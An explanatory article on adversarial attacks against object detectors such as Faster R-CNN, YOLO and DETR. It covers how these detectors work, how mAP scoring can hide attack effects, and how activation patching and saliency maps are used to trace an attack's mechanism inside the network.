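# Explaining adversarial attacks on object detectors from their internal representations

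## How object detectors work and how they are attacked

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "dog" or "car" and a confidence score. Its task is harder than that of an image classifier, which gives the whole image one label without locating or counting the objects in it. Self-driving cars, security cameras and industrial inspection systems use object detectors, so a detector's mistakes can have serious consequences.

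An adversarial attack on an object detector is a change to an image, computed to make the detector fail, that leaves the image easy for most people to interpret. The change can be a faint pattern over every pixel or a single conspicuous printed square. Both kinds can make the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, mislabel an object or misplace its box.

Most research on these attacks measures only how much a detector's accuracy drops from ordinary images to attacked ones. A smaller body of work examines the network's internal computations. Researchers compare what the network computes on the original image (the clean run) with what it computes on the same image under attack (the attacked run), and try to find where the failure started and how it reached the output. To follow that work, readers need to know roughly how a detector gets from pixels to boxes and what the usual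 accuracy score doesn't measure.

### Activations and feature maps

An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that a network computes between input and output. In most detectors, the first activations come from a backbone, a stack of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. This produces a feature map, a grid of activations where each position corresponds to a region of the image. The next layer applies filters to that grid, and at intervals the network reduces the grid's resolution, so a deep feature map has few positions and a long vector at each.

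An activation's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. The output of a three-by-three filter on the raw image depends on nine pixels, the output of a second one on top of it depends on twenty-five, and the field keeps growing as more such filters are stacked. At a given depth, a small sticker in one corner can change only the activations whose receptive fields overlap it.

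Engineers usually train the backbone to classify images before adapting it to detection. This is one reason to expect findings about classifiers to carry over to detectors, at least in part. Much of the finer-grained work on attacks has been on classifiers.

### Faster R-CNN: propose regions, then label them

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. It first finds regions that might hold an object of any kind, then decides what is in each. In the larger of its two versions, the backbone has 13 convolutional layers, and its last feature map has one position for every 16 pixels in each direction. A photograph of a dog beside a parked car, 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, therefore becomes a grid of about 60 by 40 positions.

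A small network, the region proposal network, slides over this grid and turns each three-by-three window of positions into a vector of 512 numbers. The receptive field of that vector is 228 pixels across, so a window over the dog's head also takes in much of the dog and perhaps some of the car. Each position comes with nine anchors, which are reference boxes of three sizes and three shapes. For every anchor the network outputs an objectness score, its estimate of whether any object is there, and four offsets that move and stretch the anchor to fit. The horizontal pair is

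t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a  and  t_w = log(w / w_a),

where x and w are the centre and width of the predicted box, and x_a and w_a are those of the anchor. The vertical pair follows the same pattern. With an anchor 128 pixels wide, a t_x of 0.25 moves the box 32 pixels to the right, and a t_w of 0.25 makes it 28% wider. An attack that altered nothing except these four numbers could push a box off its object while the objectness score stayed high.

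The photograph has about 20,000 anchors, and dozens of them overlap the dog. The detector removes redundant boxes with non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the limit at this stage is 0.7. About 2,000 boxes remain, and the 300 with the highest scores become proposals. The second stage, the region head, cuts out the part of the shared feature map under each proposal, pools it to a fixed size, and computes a score for each class and a final correction to the box.

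Using the smaller backbone, Ren and colleagues tested how much each output of the proposal stage matters by switching it off. When they discarded the objectness scores and drew 100 proposals at random, accuracy fell from 55.1 to 44.6. With 1,000 random proposals, it fell only from 56.3 to 55.8. Objectness therefore matters mainly for choosing which proposals to keep when only a few are passed on. If an attack lowers the objectness scores over the dog, the detector can discard the dog's proposals before the region head processes them, even if the head would have labelled the dog correctly.

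The version that researchers now usually inspect adds a feature pyramid, a set of maps of the same image at several scales. *DetectorDetective*, by Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, presents a visual tool for comparing clean and attacked images inside this version, and the tool's views are a fair list of what can be inspected. The pyramid has five feature maps, P2 to P6, ranging from fine grids for small objects to coarse grids with large receptive fields. The proposal network adds a map of objectness and a map of box offsets. It passes on at most 1,000 boxes, which the region head turns into at most 100 final detections with labels and scores.

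### YOLO: everything in one pass

The YOLO family ("you only look once") drops the separate proposal stage. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes it with the single-stage detectors, which predict box coordinates and class labels directly. After the backbone, each position on the prediction grid stands for a place where an object might be, and the network outputs a box, an objectness score and a score for each class at once for that place. The first YOLO had no anchors, but some later versions, including YOLOv4, use them much as Faster R-CNN does.

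The dog covers several grid positions, so several of them produce a box for it. Non-maximum suppression again removes the duplicates, this time at the end and separately for each class. Among the "dog" boxes whose confidence is above a threshold, the detector keeps the most confident one and discards the others that overlap it.

Researchers can inspect two sets of activations here: the backbone's feature maps and the raw grid of predictions before the clean-up. The raw grid is easy to overlook but very useful, because it shows differences between failures that can look much the same in the final list of boxes. If the dog disappears from the output under attack, its objectness may have collapsed. Or the objectness may have stayed high while the class scores spread out over "dog", "cat" and "sheep" until none cleared the threshold. Or a well-placed box may have lost out to a badly placed neighbour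 with a higher score. Some detectors, as Nguyen and colleagues note, use the class confidence instead of a separate objectness score. In those detectors, the first two cases are the same.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues reports an earlier finding that the extra stage makes Faster R-CNN harder to attack. It attributes this to the smaller receptive fields of Faster R-CNN's features compared with those in YOLOv4, which mean that a local change to the image affects fewer features. This explanation is plausible, but newer results do not support it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked eleven detectors with patches that hide people. With no defence in place, YOLOv7 scored 65.1 for detecting people after the attack, Faster R-CNN 46.4, YOLOv5 46.0 and the two-stage Mask R-CNN 28.9. The detectors may have had different scores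 before the attack, so these results cannot refute the receptive-field explanation, but they make it unlikely that the number of stages alone determines how hard a detector is to attack.

### DETR: tokens and queries

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a third design, the detection transformer, or DETR. It also starts with a convolutional backbone, but a coarser one, with one position for every 32 pixels in each direction. The photograph therefore gives a grid of about 31 by 19. DETR flattens this grid into a list of roughly 600 feature vectors, one per position, which are called tokens once they enter a transformer. Because a transformer treats its input as an unordered set, DETR also adds a code for each token's place in the image.

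The tokens pass through an encoder of six layers. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. The table of these weights is the attention map. Every token's receptive field is therefore the whole image from the first encoder layer on, which matters a good deal for attacks. Many of DETR's successors restrict this attention. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) explains that Deformable DETR and DINO let each token draw on only a few sampled positions, which greatly reduces the computation.

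The decoder also has six layers. It starts from 100 learned vectors, called object queries, each of which serves as a slot for one possible detection. In each layer, the queries exchange information with each other and take in information from the encoder's tokens. A small network then turns each query into either a labeled box or "no object". During training, each real object is matched to exactly one query, and the remaining queries learn to output "no object". As a result, DETR needs no separate step to remove duplicates. It also has no objectness score. When DETR misses the dog, the query that should have detected it has produced either "no object" or a box with a confidence too low to count as a detection.

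DETR has more to inspect than the other two designs: the backbone's feature map, the tokens and attention maps of each encoder layer, and the queries of each decoder layer with their attention weights over the image. Carion and colleagues examined several of these on clean images. In the last encoder layer, a token on one object attended mostly to other tokens on the same object, which suggests that the encoder already separates neighbouring objects. Decoder attention fell mainly on extremities such as heads and legs. When they trained a version without encoder layers, accuracy dropped by 3.9 points overall and 6.0 points on large objects.

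Carion and colleagues trained DETR with the same prediction network attached to every decoder layer, so researchers can read the boxes the model would output after each layer. On clean images, accuracy rises by 8.2 points from the first layer to the last. On an attacked image, the same readout could show whether a detection never formed or formed in one layer and was lost in a later one.

### Bounded perturbations and patches

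In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, an attacker looks for a change δ to an image x that minimizes an adversarial loss L(x + δ), which is low when the detector is wrong in the way the attacker wants. Attacks differ in how they limit δ. A bounded perturbation may cover the whole image, but it may not change any pixel value by more than a small amount ε. A common choice for ε is 8/255, which means that no colour value shifts by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice such a change. An adversarial patch may use any colours but must stay within a small region. Patches are easy to notice, but they are the more practical threat because someone can print one and put it on a shirt or a road sign.

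Bounded perturbations and patches affect a network's activations differently. A bounded perturbation slightly alters the input to practically every activation from the first layer on. A patch changes only the pixels it covers, so in a convolutional backbone the activations in the clean and attacked runs match exactly at every position whose receptive field misses the patch. In DETR they stop matching at the first encoder layer, where every token mixes in information from all the others.

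Attackers also differ in what they know. With full access to the model (a white-box attack), they can compute how each pixel affects the loss and adjust the image accordingly. Without it (a black-box attack), they can submit images and watch the output scores, or compute the perturbation on a different detector, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. Perturbations can transfer poorly. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one attack across seven detectors, a small version of YOLOv3 lost 43% of its accuracy to the perturbation computed on itself, but only 4% on average to those computed on the other six. Researchers who study an attack afterwards need access to the model to look at its activations, but they can study attacks that were made without that access.

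Current detectors remain very vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the model. Jayasundara and colleagues cut DETR's accuracy from 42.1 to 0.97 with a perturbation bounded at 8/255, while random noise of the same size only lowered it to 39.9. They also cut the accuracy of EVA, a detector with over a billion parameters, from 62.1 to 11.56. An attacker with access to only the output scores can still do a lot of damage. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) suppressed the top detection in 77.5% of images on YOLOv5 and in 59.1% on the transformer-based YOLOS.

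A detector that loses little accuracy under one attack may still be vulnerable to another. In the seven-detector comparison, DETR lost only 8% of its accuracy even when the perturbation was computed on DETR itself, under a slightly looser limit of 10/255, and Nguyen and colleagues counted it among the relatively robust models. Two years later, a different attack eliminated nearly all of its detections within a tighter limit.

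Patches not tuned to a detector are less effective. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches made for image classifiers lowered Faster R-CNN's score only from 36.88 to 33.62. Adding natural noise to the image lowered it to 20.89, but without a score for noise alone, it is hard to tell how much of the second drop the patch caused.

### Four symptoms

A detector under attack can go wrong in four ways, and often in several at once.

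A missed object is one the detector no longer reports. Attacks with this aim are called vanishing or hiding attacks, and they include the patches that stop detectors from finding people in surveillance footage. An invented object is a detection where there is nothing. In one example from DetectorDetective, the detector reports several objects in the empty sky of a kite photograph. A mislabelled object keeps its box but changes class. MohajerAnsari and colleagues show a detector that identifies a boat with a confidence of 0.91, then labels it a cat with a confidence of 0.92 when a patch 60 pixels wide is added. A displaced object keeps its label, but its box moves or changes size, as happens to a train in another DetectorDetective example.

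A typical detector's training objective sums losses for class, objectness and box position, and an attacker can target any of them. Matching each symptom to one part of the network may be too simple, but lower objectness should cause missed objects, higher objectness should cause false detections, distorted class scores should cause wrong labels, and distorted offsets should cause displaced boxes.

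The attacks that Nguyen and colleagues catalogue make objects vanish in at least five ways. Some lower the objectness score, some lower the class confidence, some raise the score for "background", and some attack the region proposal network so that later stages never receive the object. Others leave the object unchanged and alter its surroundings, since detectors also use context. A missed detection therefore narrows down the possible causes, but choosing among them requires evidence from inside the network.

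### What the accuracy score measures

When scoring a detector, evaluators usually count a predicted box as correct if its label matches that of the true box and its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5 (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*).

Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 40 pixels to the right. They overlap in an area of 60 by 100, or 6,000 square pixels, and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,000 = 14,000. The IoU is 6,000/14,000, or about 0.43, so the predicted box fails a threshold of 0.5, even though a person looking at the picture might well say the detector had found the object. If the shift were 20 pixels, the IoU would be 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67, and the box would pass.

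COCO, the standard collection of test images, uses ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box shifted by 20 pixels passes the first four (0.50 to 0.65) and fails the other six. The box shifted by 40 pixels fails all ten. Even a box shifted by 10 pixels, with an IoU of 0.82, fails three.

The evaluator uses the correct and incorrect boxes to compute average precision separately for each class and threshold. It ranks all the boxes with that class label by confidence and goes down the list. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall, using the highest precision available at each level or above. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of these values over all classes and, on COCO, over the ten thresholds as well.

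So much averaging loses information. Imagine a test set with ten dogs, each in a true box of 100 by 100 pixels, and a detector that finds all ten perfectly. Its score for "dog" is 100. Now subject it to four different attacks:

| What the attack does | Average precision at IoU 0.50 | Average precision at IoU 0.75 | Mean over the ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dogs go missing | 40 | 40 | 40 |
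| Six dogs get the label "cat" | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fifteen invented dogs appear, all with higher confidence than the real ones | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All ten boxes shift by 20 pixels | 100 | 0 | 40 |

In the third row the detector still finds every real dog, but by the time it has done so its list holds 25 boxes, and 10 correct out of 25 is 40%. Had the fifteen invented dogs come in with lower confidence than the real ones, the score would have stayed at 100, and the attack would not have shown up at all. The fourth row is the only one that the separate thresholds give away. (The wrong labels in the second row may also cost the class "cat" some points, depending on what else is in the images.)

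Papers also define mAP differently. Carion and colleagues report 40.2 for one Faster R-CNN model when they average over the ten IoU thresholds and 61.0 when they use IoU 0.5 alone, so a reader comparing two papers can mistake a different definition for a change in robustness. Counting missed and false detections separately helps somewhat to identify an attack's effect. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a rise in missed objects signals vanishing or mislabelling, and a rise in false detections signals fabrication or mislabelling, so neither count alone separates mislabelling from the other effect.

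Their own measurements show the same ambiguity. They ran two bounded attacks on Faster R-CNN with a single query each, one designed to make objects vanish and the other to change their labels. The clean score was 58.1, which, judging by its level, is for IoU 0.5 only. The first attack lowered it to 44.8 and the second to 44.0. On YOLOv3, the same attacks lowered the score from 52.8 to 39.9 and 39.2, respectively.

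## What makes an explanation of an attack mechanistic

Researchers look at activations to find out how an attack works. But many true statements about activations don't explain the attack, and researchers can easily go from a weak claim to a much stronger one without noticing.

Philosophers of science mostly agree on what a mechanistic explanation needs. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), such an explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism, the causal interactions between them, and the organization through which they produce the phenomenon. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, defines a mechanism more briefly as a causal chain from a cause to its effect. For an attack on a detector, the chain starts with altered pixels and ends with a wrong or missing box.

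### Four claims about an activation

Suppose a printed patch makes a detector miss a dog, and a researcher reports that a certain activation in the backbone "is involved". That could mean any of these:

1. The activation changed. Its value in the attacked run differs from its value in the clean run.
2. The change is readable. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can tell from this activation that the image is under attack, or what the attack did to the dog.
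3. The change contributes to the error. If this activation had kept its clean value, the detector would have done better.
4. The change and its route to the output account for the error. The researcher can name the later computations that carried the change to the missing box, and undoing them leaves little of the error.

A researcher can show that an attack changed an activation by subtracting its value on the clean image from its value on the attacked image. A bounded perturbation nearly always changes the activation, so the difference means little until the researcher compares it with the difference caused by random noise of the same size. To show that the change is readable, the researcher needs a probe that succeeds on images outside its training set. Such a probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that the rest of the detector uses it.

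Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, divides interpretability methods into observational and interventional, and proposes using both on adversarial examples. Observation alone can't establish that a change in an activation contributes to an error, because the activation can change alongside the error without helping to produce it. The researcher has to alter the activation and see what happens to the output. Explaining the error also requires intervening on the connections between activations and testing other possible routes to it.

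Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that neither readability nor contribution guarantees the other. They studied a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic images, with no detector or attack involved. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, yet copying such tokens between images with different counts left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, but copying one object's token could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The study covers only one small model on a very artificial task, but one clear counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee.

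The confusion is common. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. That figure partly reflects word choice, because the annotators relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely.

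### Activation replacement in both directions

Activation replacement is the main tool for testing whether a change contributes. Most papers call it activation patching, which is easy to confuse with adversarial patches. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the network. To adapt it to an attack, the researcher first runs the network on the clean image and saves the activations, then runs it on the attacked image and records the score. In the third run, the researcher uses the attacked image again but overwrites the activation at one chosen place with its saved clean value, and the network computes everything after that place as usual.

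The restored share expresses the result as a fraction of the loss:

R = (score after replacement − attacked score) / (clean score − attacked score).

If the dog's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.1 under attack and replacement brings it back to 0.5, R is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The formula also works for a score that should be low. If an attack raises the confidence for a dog that isn't in the image from 0.1 to 0.9 and replacement lowers it to 0.3, R is (−0.6)/(−0.8), or 0.75. Zhang and Nanda used this ratio on language models, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses it on a model for tabular data. In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu applied it to an image classifier, pairing an ordinary image with its adversarial version.

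We can also reverse the experiment by putting the attacked value into the clean run. The matching measure is the share of the damage that this replacement causes by itself: (clean score − score after replacement) / (clean score − attacked score). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the restoring direction "denoising" and the corrupting direction "noising", and stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a clean value here is sufficient to restore the correct behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep that behaviour.

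Suppose a detector's dog score is equal to a single activation, h2. An attack lowers h2 from 1 to 0.2 and raises another activation, h1, from 2 to 7. On a map of differences, h1 would stand out and h2 would be easy to miss. A probe could also use h1 to detect the attack, since the rule "above 4.5 means attacked" classifies both runs correctly. But h1 has no effect on the score, so its change did not cause the error. Restoring h1 to 2 leaves the score at 0.2, so R = (0.2 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0. Restoring h2 to 1 brings the score back to 1, so R = 1. Corrupting the clean run leads to the same conclusion, since the attacked value of h1 leaves the score at 1 and the attacked value of h2 lowers it to 0.2.

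Now suppose the score is the larger of two activations, max(h2, h3), as it might be if the detector could recognize the dog by either its head or its legs. The attack lowers both from 1 to 0.2, so the score falls to 0.2. Restoring h2 alone gives max(1, 0.2) = 1, so R = 1, and restoring h3 alone does the same. A researcher who only restored h2 would conclude that it was the whole cause of the failure. But putting the attacked value of h2 into the clean run gives max(0.2, 1) = 1, so the score doesn't change, and the same is true for h3. The two tests give different results because restoring either activation is enough to recover the detection, while the attack had to lower both to prevent it.

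Other ways of combining the two activations give other patterns:

| Score | R when one clean value goes into the attacked run | Share of damage when one attacked value goes into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of h2 and h3 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller of h2 and h3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of h2 and h3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this, with OR, AND and ADDER gates in place of the three rows. Corrupting components one at a time misses the members of an OR gate, and restoring them one at a time misses the members of an AND gate. Most methods that search language models for the components behind a behaviour only corrupt components, so they tend to miss backups. A study of attacks that only restored clean values would instead miss components that have to work together. If an attack broke two components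 and the detector required both, restoring either one alone would give R = 0, and the researcher might dismiss both.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend running both tests. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores the same sets of components in both directions and reports a trade-off between the two. Replacing activations in combination would also help, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. A layer with 1,000 channels has nearly 500,000 pairs of channels.

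### Following the route to the output

A restored share of 1 can be uninformative. In the version of Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid, the later stages receive all their information about the image through the maps P2 to P6, so replacing all five with their clean values restores the clean output exactly, whatever the attack was. The same holds for the full set of tokens leaving DETR's encoder. The problem is less obvious with adversarial patches. In a convolutional backbone, a patch changes only the positions within its reach, so restoring just those positions restores the entire layer and gives a restored share of 1, which shows only how far the filters reach.

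Results are more informative when fewer components are replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda consider getting 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than getting 90% from 10%. They also warn that a clean value from a late layer already includes the effects of all the clean computation before it. A high R late in the network can therefore show where the damage passes through without showing where it began.

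To trace the route, a researcher can let the replaced value reach only one of the later components that use it, a variant usually called path patching. Faster R-CNN suits this method because its proposal network and region head share the backbone features. If restoring the clean features over a dog restores its detection, the researcher can then give those features to the proposal network alone, leaving the region head with the attacked ones. If the dog is detected again, the attack worked by suppressing proposals. If it is instead detected when only the region head gets the clean features, the proposals survived and the attack disrupted the labelling. If both components need the clean features, the attack did both kinds of damage, and the detector fits the "smaller of the two" row in the table.

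A route from the patch through A and B to the dog's score needs to be tested from end to end, unless all of A's effects have to pass through B. It isn't enough to show separately that the patch lowers A, that A affects B, and that B affects the score. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but nobody would conclude that the boulder saved the hiker's life. In a network, too, A can strongly affect B, and B the output, while A has almost no effect on the output, perhaps because A also triggers something that cancels the change.

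*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts a mechanistic explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Reproducing the model's outputs is not enough. In the dog example, "the patch suppresses objectness" should therefore predict not only that the box disappears, but also that objectness falls over the dog while the class scores stay high, and that restoring objectness brings the box back. These predictions should also hold on photographs that were not used to form the hypothesis.

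### What is different about detectors

Much of the advice on replacement comes from work on language models, where the output of interest is often a single next word. A detector may return 100 boxes, so the researcher must choose which score to use before computing R. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the search for a mechanism typically begins by characterizing the phenomenon. The disappearance of a particular dog's box is a much better phenomenon to explain than a 14-point fall in mAP, because errors with different causes can add up to that fall.

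To follow one dog through an attack, a researcher has to match its box in the clean run to a box in the attacked run. Matching by label and overlap, as evaluators do, fails when the attack succeeds, because a mislabelled dog has the wrong label, a displaced box overlaps too little, and a missing box can't be matched. Comparing the raw predictions before non-maximum suppression is safer. An anchor is the same reference box in both runs, so the researcher can compare its scores directly. The best anchor for the dog may still change under attack, which is a reason to follow all the anchors that overlap the dog. DETR's queries pose a similar problem. Query 17, for example, starts from the same learned vector in both runs, but if another query detects the dog in the attacked run, a drop in query 17's confidence does not mean the detector missed the dog.

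Replacing activations also requires matching them between the two runs. Clean and attacked images have the same size, so their backbone features line up position by position. But the region head's activations belong to proposals, and the attacked run may produce different proposals in a different order. Copying the activations for "proposal 17" could therefore put a car's features where a dog's should be. The researcher can impose the same proposals on both runs, but then can't detect damage done through the proposal stage. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that process images and text, solves a similar problem with prompts of different lengths by lining up the two runs according to distance from the answer.

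The measured effect of a replacement also depends on whether we use one box's score or mAP. Suppose the dog's confidence has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, and the detector reports only boxes above 0.5. In a count of detections, a replacement that raises the confidence to 0.48 restores nothing, while one that raises it to 0.52 counts as a full recovery. Measured by confidence, they restore 0.475 and 0.525 of the loss. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding the important components and accept pass-or-fail measures mainly for confirming a hypothesis.

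They trust the logit difference most. This is the raw score of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer, before the network turns the scores into probabilities. For a detector, it could be the raw score for "dog" minus the one for "cat" or "no object". This measure can also mislead, because a replacement that scrambles the network will lower the score of a confident wrong answer and so look like a recovery. The two raw scores are therefore worth checking separately.

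mAP does catch side effects that a single box's score misses, such as a replacement that rescues the dog and invents three cats. But the restored share of mAP depends on the type of error. Take again the fifteen invented dogs that outrank ten real ones and lower average precision from 100 to 40. A replacement that removes five of the fifteen raises precision to 10 out of 20, or 50, so R is 10/60, about 0.17. If the attack instead hides six of the ten dogs, a replacement that brings back two of them raises average precision to 60, and R is 0.33. Both replacements undo a third of the errors. An average over many images is also ambiguous, because an R of 0.5 can mean that every image half recovered or that half of them recovered completely. The sensible course is to look for the mechanism with individual boxes and use mAP to check how much of the total damage it covers.

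### How replacement can mislead

After a replacement, the network holds one activation from the clean run and its neighbours from the attacked run, a mixture that no image may ever produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that such mixtures are very hard to avoid. For example, suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r, with two activations as the coordinates, measured from the centre. Copying the horizontal coordinate of the point on the right edge, (r, 0), into the point at the top, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough replacements, this will happen for any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

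Moving activations outside their natural range does no harm if the change doesn't affect later layers. To show when it does harm, Grant and colleagues built a tiny network in which three units add up to a score, and any score above 0 means class A. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. They tried to change the network's output from class B to class A by adding the average difference between the two classes' activations. For one class B input, the score rose from 0 to 0.5, and the whole increase came from the third unit. The change relied on a path that natural inputs never use, so its apparent success did not show how the network recognizes class A. When they moved the altered activations back into the natural range, the effect disappeared.

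This can easily happen in detectors. If a researcher copies clean features into a square around the dog, clean values meet attacked ones along the square's border, and filters that straddle the border may respond to an edge that neither image contains. The attacked activations may also already lie outside the natural range, so a comparison with ordinary photographs can't show whether the replacement caused the problem. Some checks take little effort. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for a type of language model, includes a version of replacement that tracks how far the altered activations stray. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends control experiments that replace unrelated activations, which should restore nothing. Grant and colleagues also advise repeating the test in different contexts, because a replacement that looks harmless in one may change the output in another.

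The size of the replaced region also matters. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that a single token in an image classifier often carries too little information to have much effect, so they replaced its immediate neighbours too. They stopped replacing tokens about two thirds of the way through the network, since tokens in later layers mix in more of the background. However, *CRAFT* limits replacement to eight tokens because larger windows overwrite unrelated information and make every layer look about equally important.

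Networks can also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe language models in which backup components take over when a researcher disables the main one. In one study, the backups made up roughly 70% of the loss, so the main component appeared to have less than a third of its real effect. Other components lower the score of the correct answer, so replacing only the helpful ones can push R above 1. R can also exceed 1 when an attack barely changes the score. If the score falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, a random rise of 0.04 gives R = 2.

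Finally, a restored share depends on how the two inputs differ. Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where a language model recalls facts, once by corrupting the input with random noise and once by swapping in a different subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. Because the attack is what needs explaining, a researcher can't replace it with a gentler corruption, but can repeat the experiment with other attacks on the same photographs. If the important activations differ between attacks, they help explain a particular attack rather than a general weakness of the detector.

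## Comparing feature maps and saliency maps with and without the attack

The simplest way to compare the clean and attacked runs is to visualize them as feature maps or saliency maps. A feature map, drawn as a heat map, shows how strongly the network responds at each position. A saliency map shows which regions of the image most influenced a chosen output, as estimated by an attribution method. Either can reveal a change under attack, but not whether the change caused the error.

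### Turning activations into pictures

A feature map usually has hundreds of channels, but a picture shows only one brightness value per position, so the channels have to be combined, and the method of combining them can hide an attack. Suppose that over the dog one channel responds to fur and another to metal, with values of 3 and 1 in the clean run and 1 and 3 in the attacked run. The average is 2 in both runs, so the pictures match over the dog, even though the activations are now better evidence for a car than for a dog. Scaling can also hide changes. If the software scales each picture by its own maximum value, an attack that halves all the activations leaves the picture unchanged. Two maps that look alike are therefore weak evidence that the attack did not affect that layer.

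A saliency map combines the channels according to their influence on one output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the most familiar way of doing this, and tested it on image classifiers and captioning models. Write A_ijk for the activation of channel k at position (i, j) in the last convolutional layer, and Y for the score of a class. The method computes a weight for each channel and then a brightness for each position:

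w_k = the average of ∂Y/∂A_ijk over all positions (i, j)

H_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_ijk)

The derivative measures how fast the score would rise if that activation rose slightly. A position is bright if it has strong activations in channels that tend to raise the score.

A detector has a separate score for every box, which makes averaging the gradients over positions a problem. For example, a feature map might have four positions in a row, with a dog at the second and another at the fourth, and a single channel for fur with the values 0, 2, 0, 2. Only the second position affects the score of the left dog's box, so the gradients are 0, 0.8, 0, 0 and the channel's weight, their average, is 0.2. The resulting map is 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4, which marks both dogs equally even though the right one had no influence on this box.

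*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) solved this by giving each position its own weight. It smooths the gradients over neighbouring positions to reduce noise, then multiplies each activation by the smoothed gradient at the same position. Without the smoothing, the map in the example becomes 0, 1.6, 0, 0, and the second dog disappears from it. Y can also be a box coordinate, which is useful for studying attacks that displace boxes. In crowded scenes, the maps still extend onto neighbouring objects. *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) also produces a separate map for each detection, so two Labradors in one photograph get one each.

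D-RISE, an older method, avoids gradients by covering the image with thousands of random masks and recording how the detection changes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduced the method and reports that gradient methods gave poor maps for the score of a single detection. D-RISE needs no access to the network's internals, but it is slow. Zhao and Chan report that it takes about three minutes for an image with 5,000 masks, compared with two milliseconds per detection for their own method.

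None of these methods was designed to compare a clean run with an attacked one. If the attack makes the detector label a dog as a cat, the researcher can draw the attacked map for the "cat" score or the "dog" score, but only the "dog" map is comparable with the clean one. If the detector no longer reports the dog at all, the researcher has to draw the map for one of the raw predictions instead. The max(0, …) in the formula also discards evidence against the class, so a patch that hides a dog by lowering its score can be dark on a standard Grad-CAM map. Reversing the sign of the gradients would make the patch visible.

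### Three images through Faster R-CNN

In 2022, Vellaichamy and colleagues used DetectorDetective to compare an object detector's feature maps and saliency maps with and without an attack. They applied a bounded perturbation to photographs from COCO and worked through three examples, each showing a different symptom of the attack.

In the clean run on a photograph of a kite, the finest map of the feature pyramid, P2, is bright only around the kite. In the attacked run, the bright spots scatter over the sky. The objectness map at that level shows the same scatter, and the detector falsely detects objects in the sky, including cars. Grad-CAM also highlights the sky.

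In a photograph of a train, the attack moves the box but doesn't change the label. P2 looks much the same in both runs, but in the box-offset maps at P6, the coarsest level, the bright areas are horizontal in the clean run, like the train, and tilted in the attacked run.

The attack makes the detector label the bear in the third photograph as a dog but leaves the bounding box intact. The coarse objectness map shows a large object in the middle with and without the attack. The proposal network's maps at P2 differ more, with a weaker response around the bear's nose under attack.

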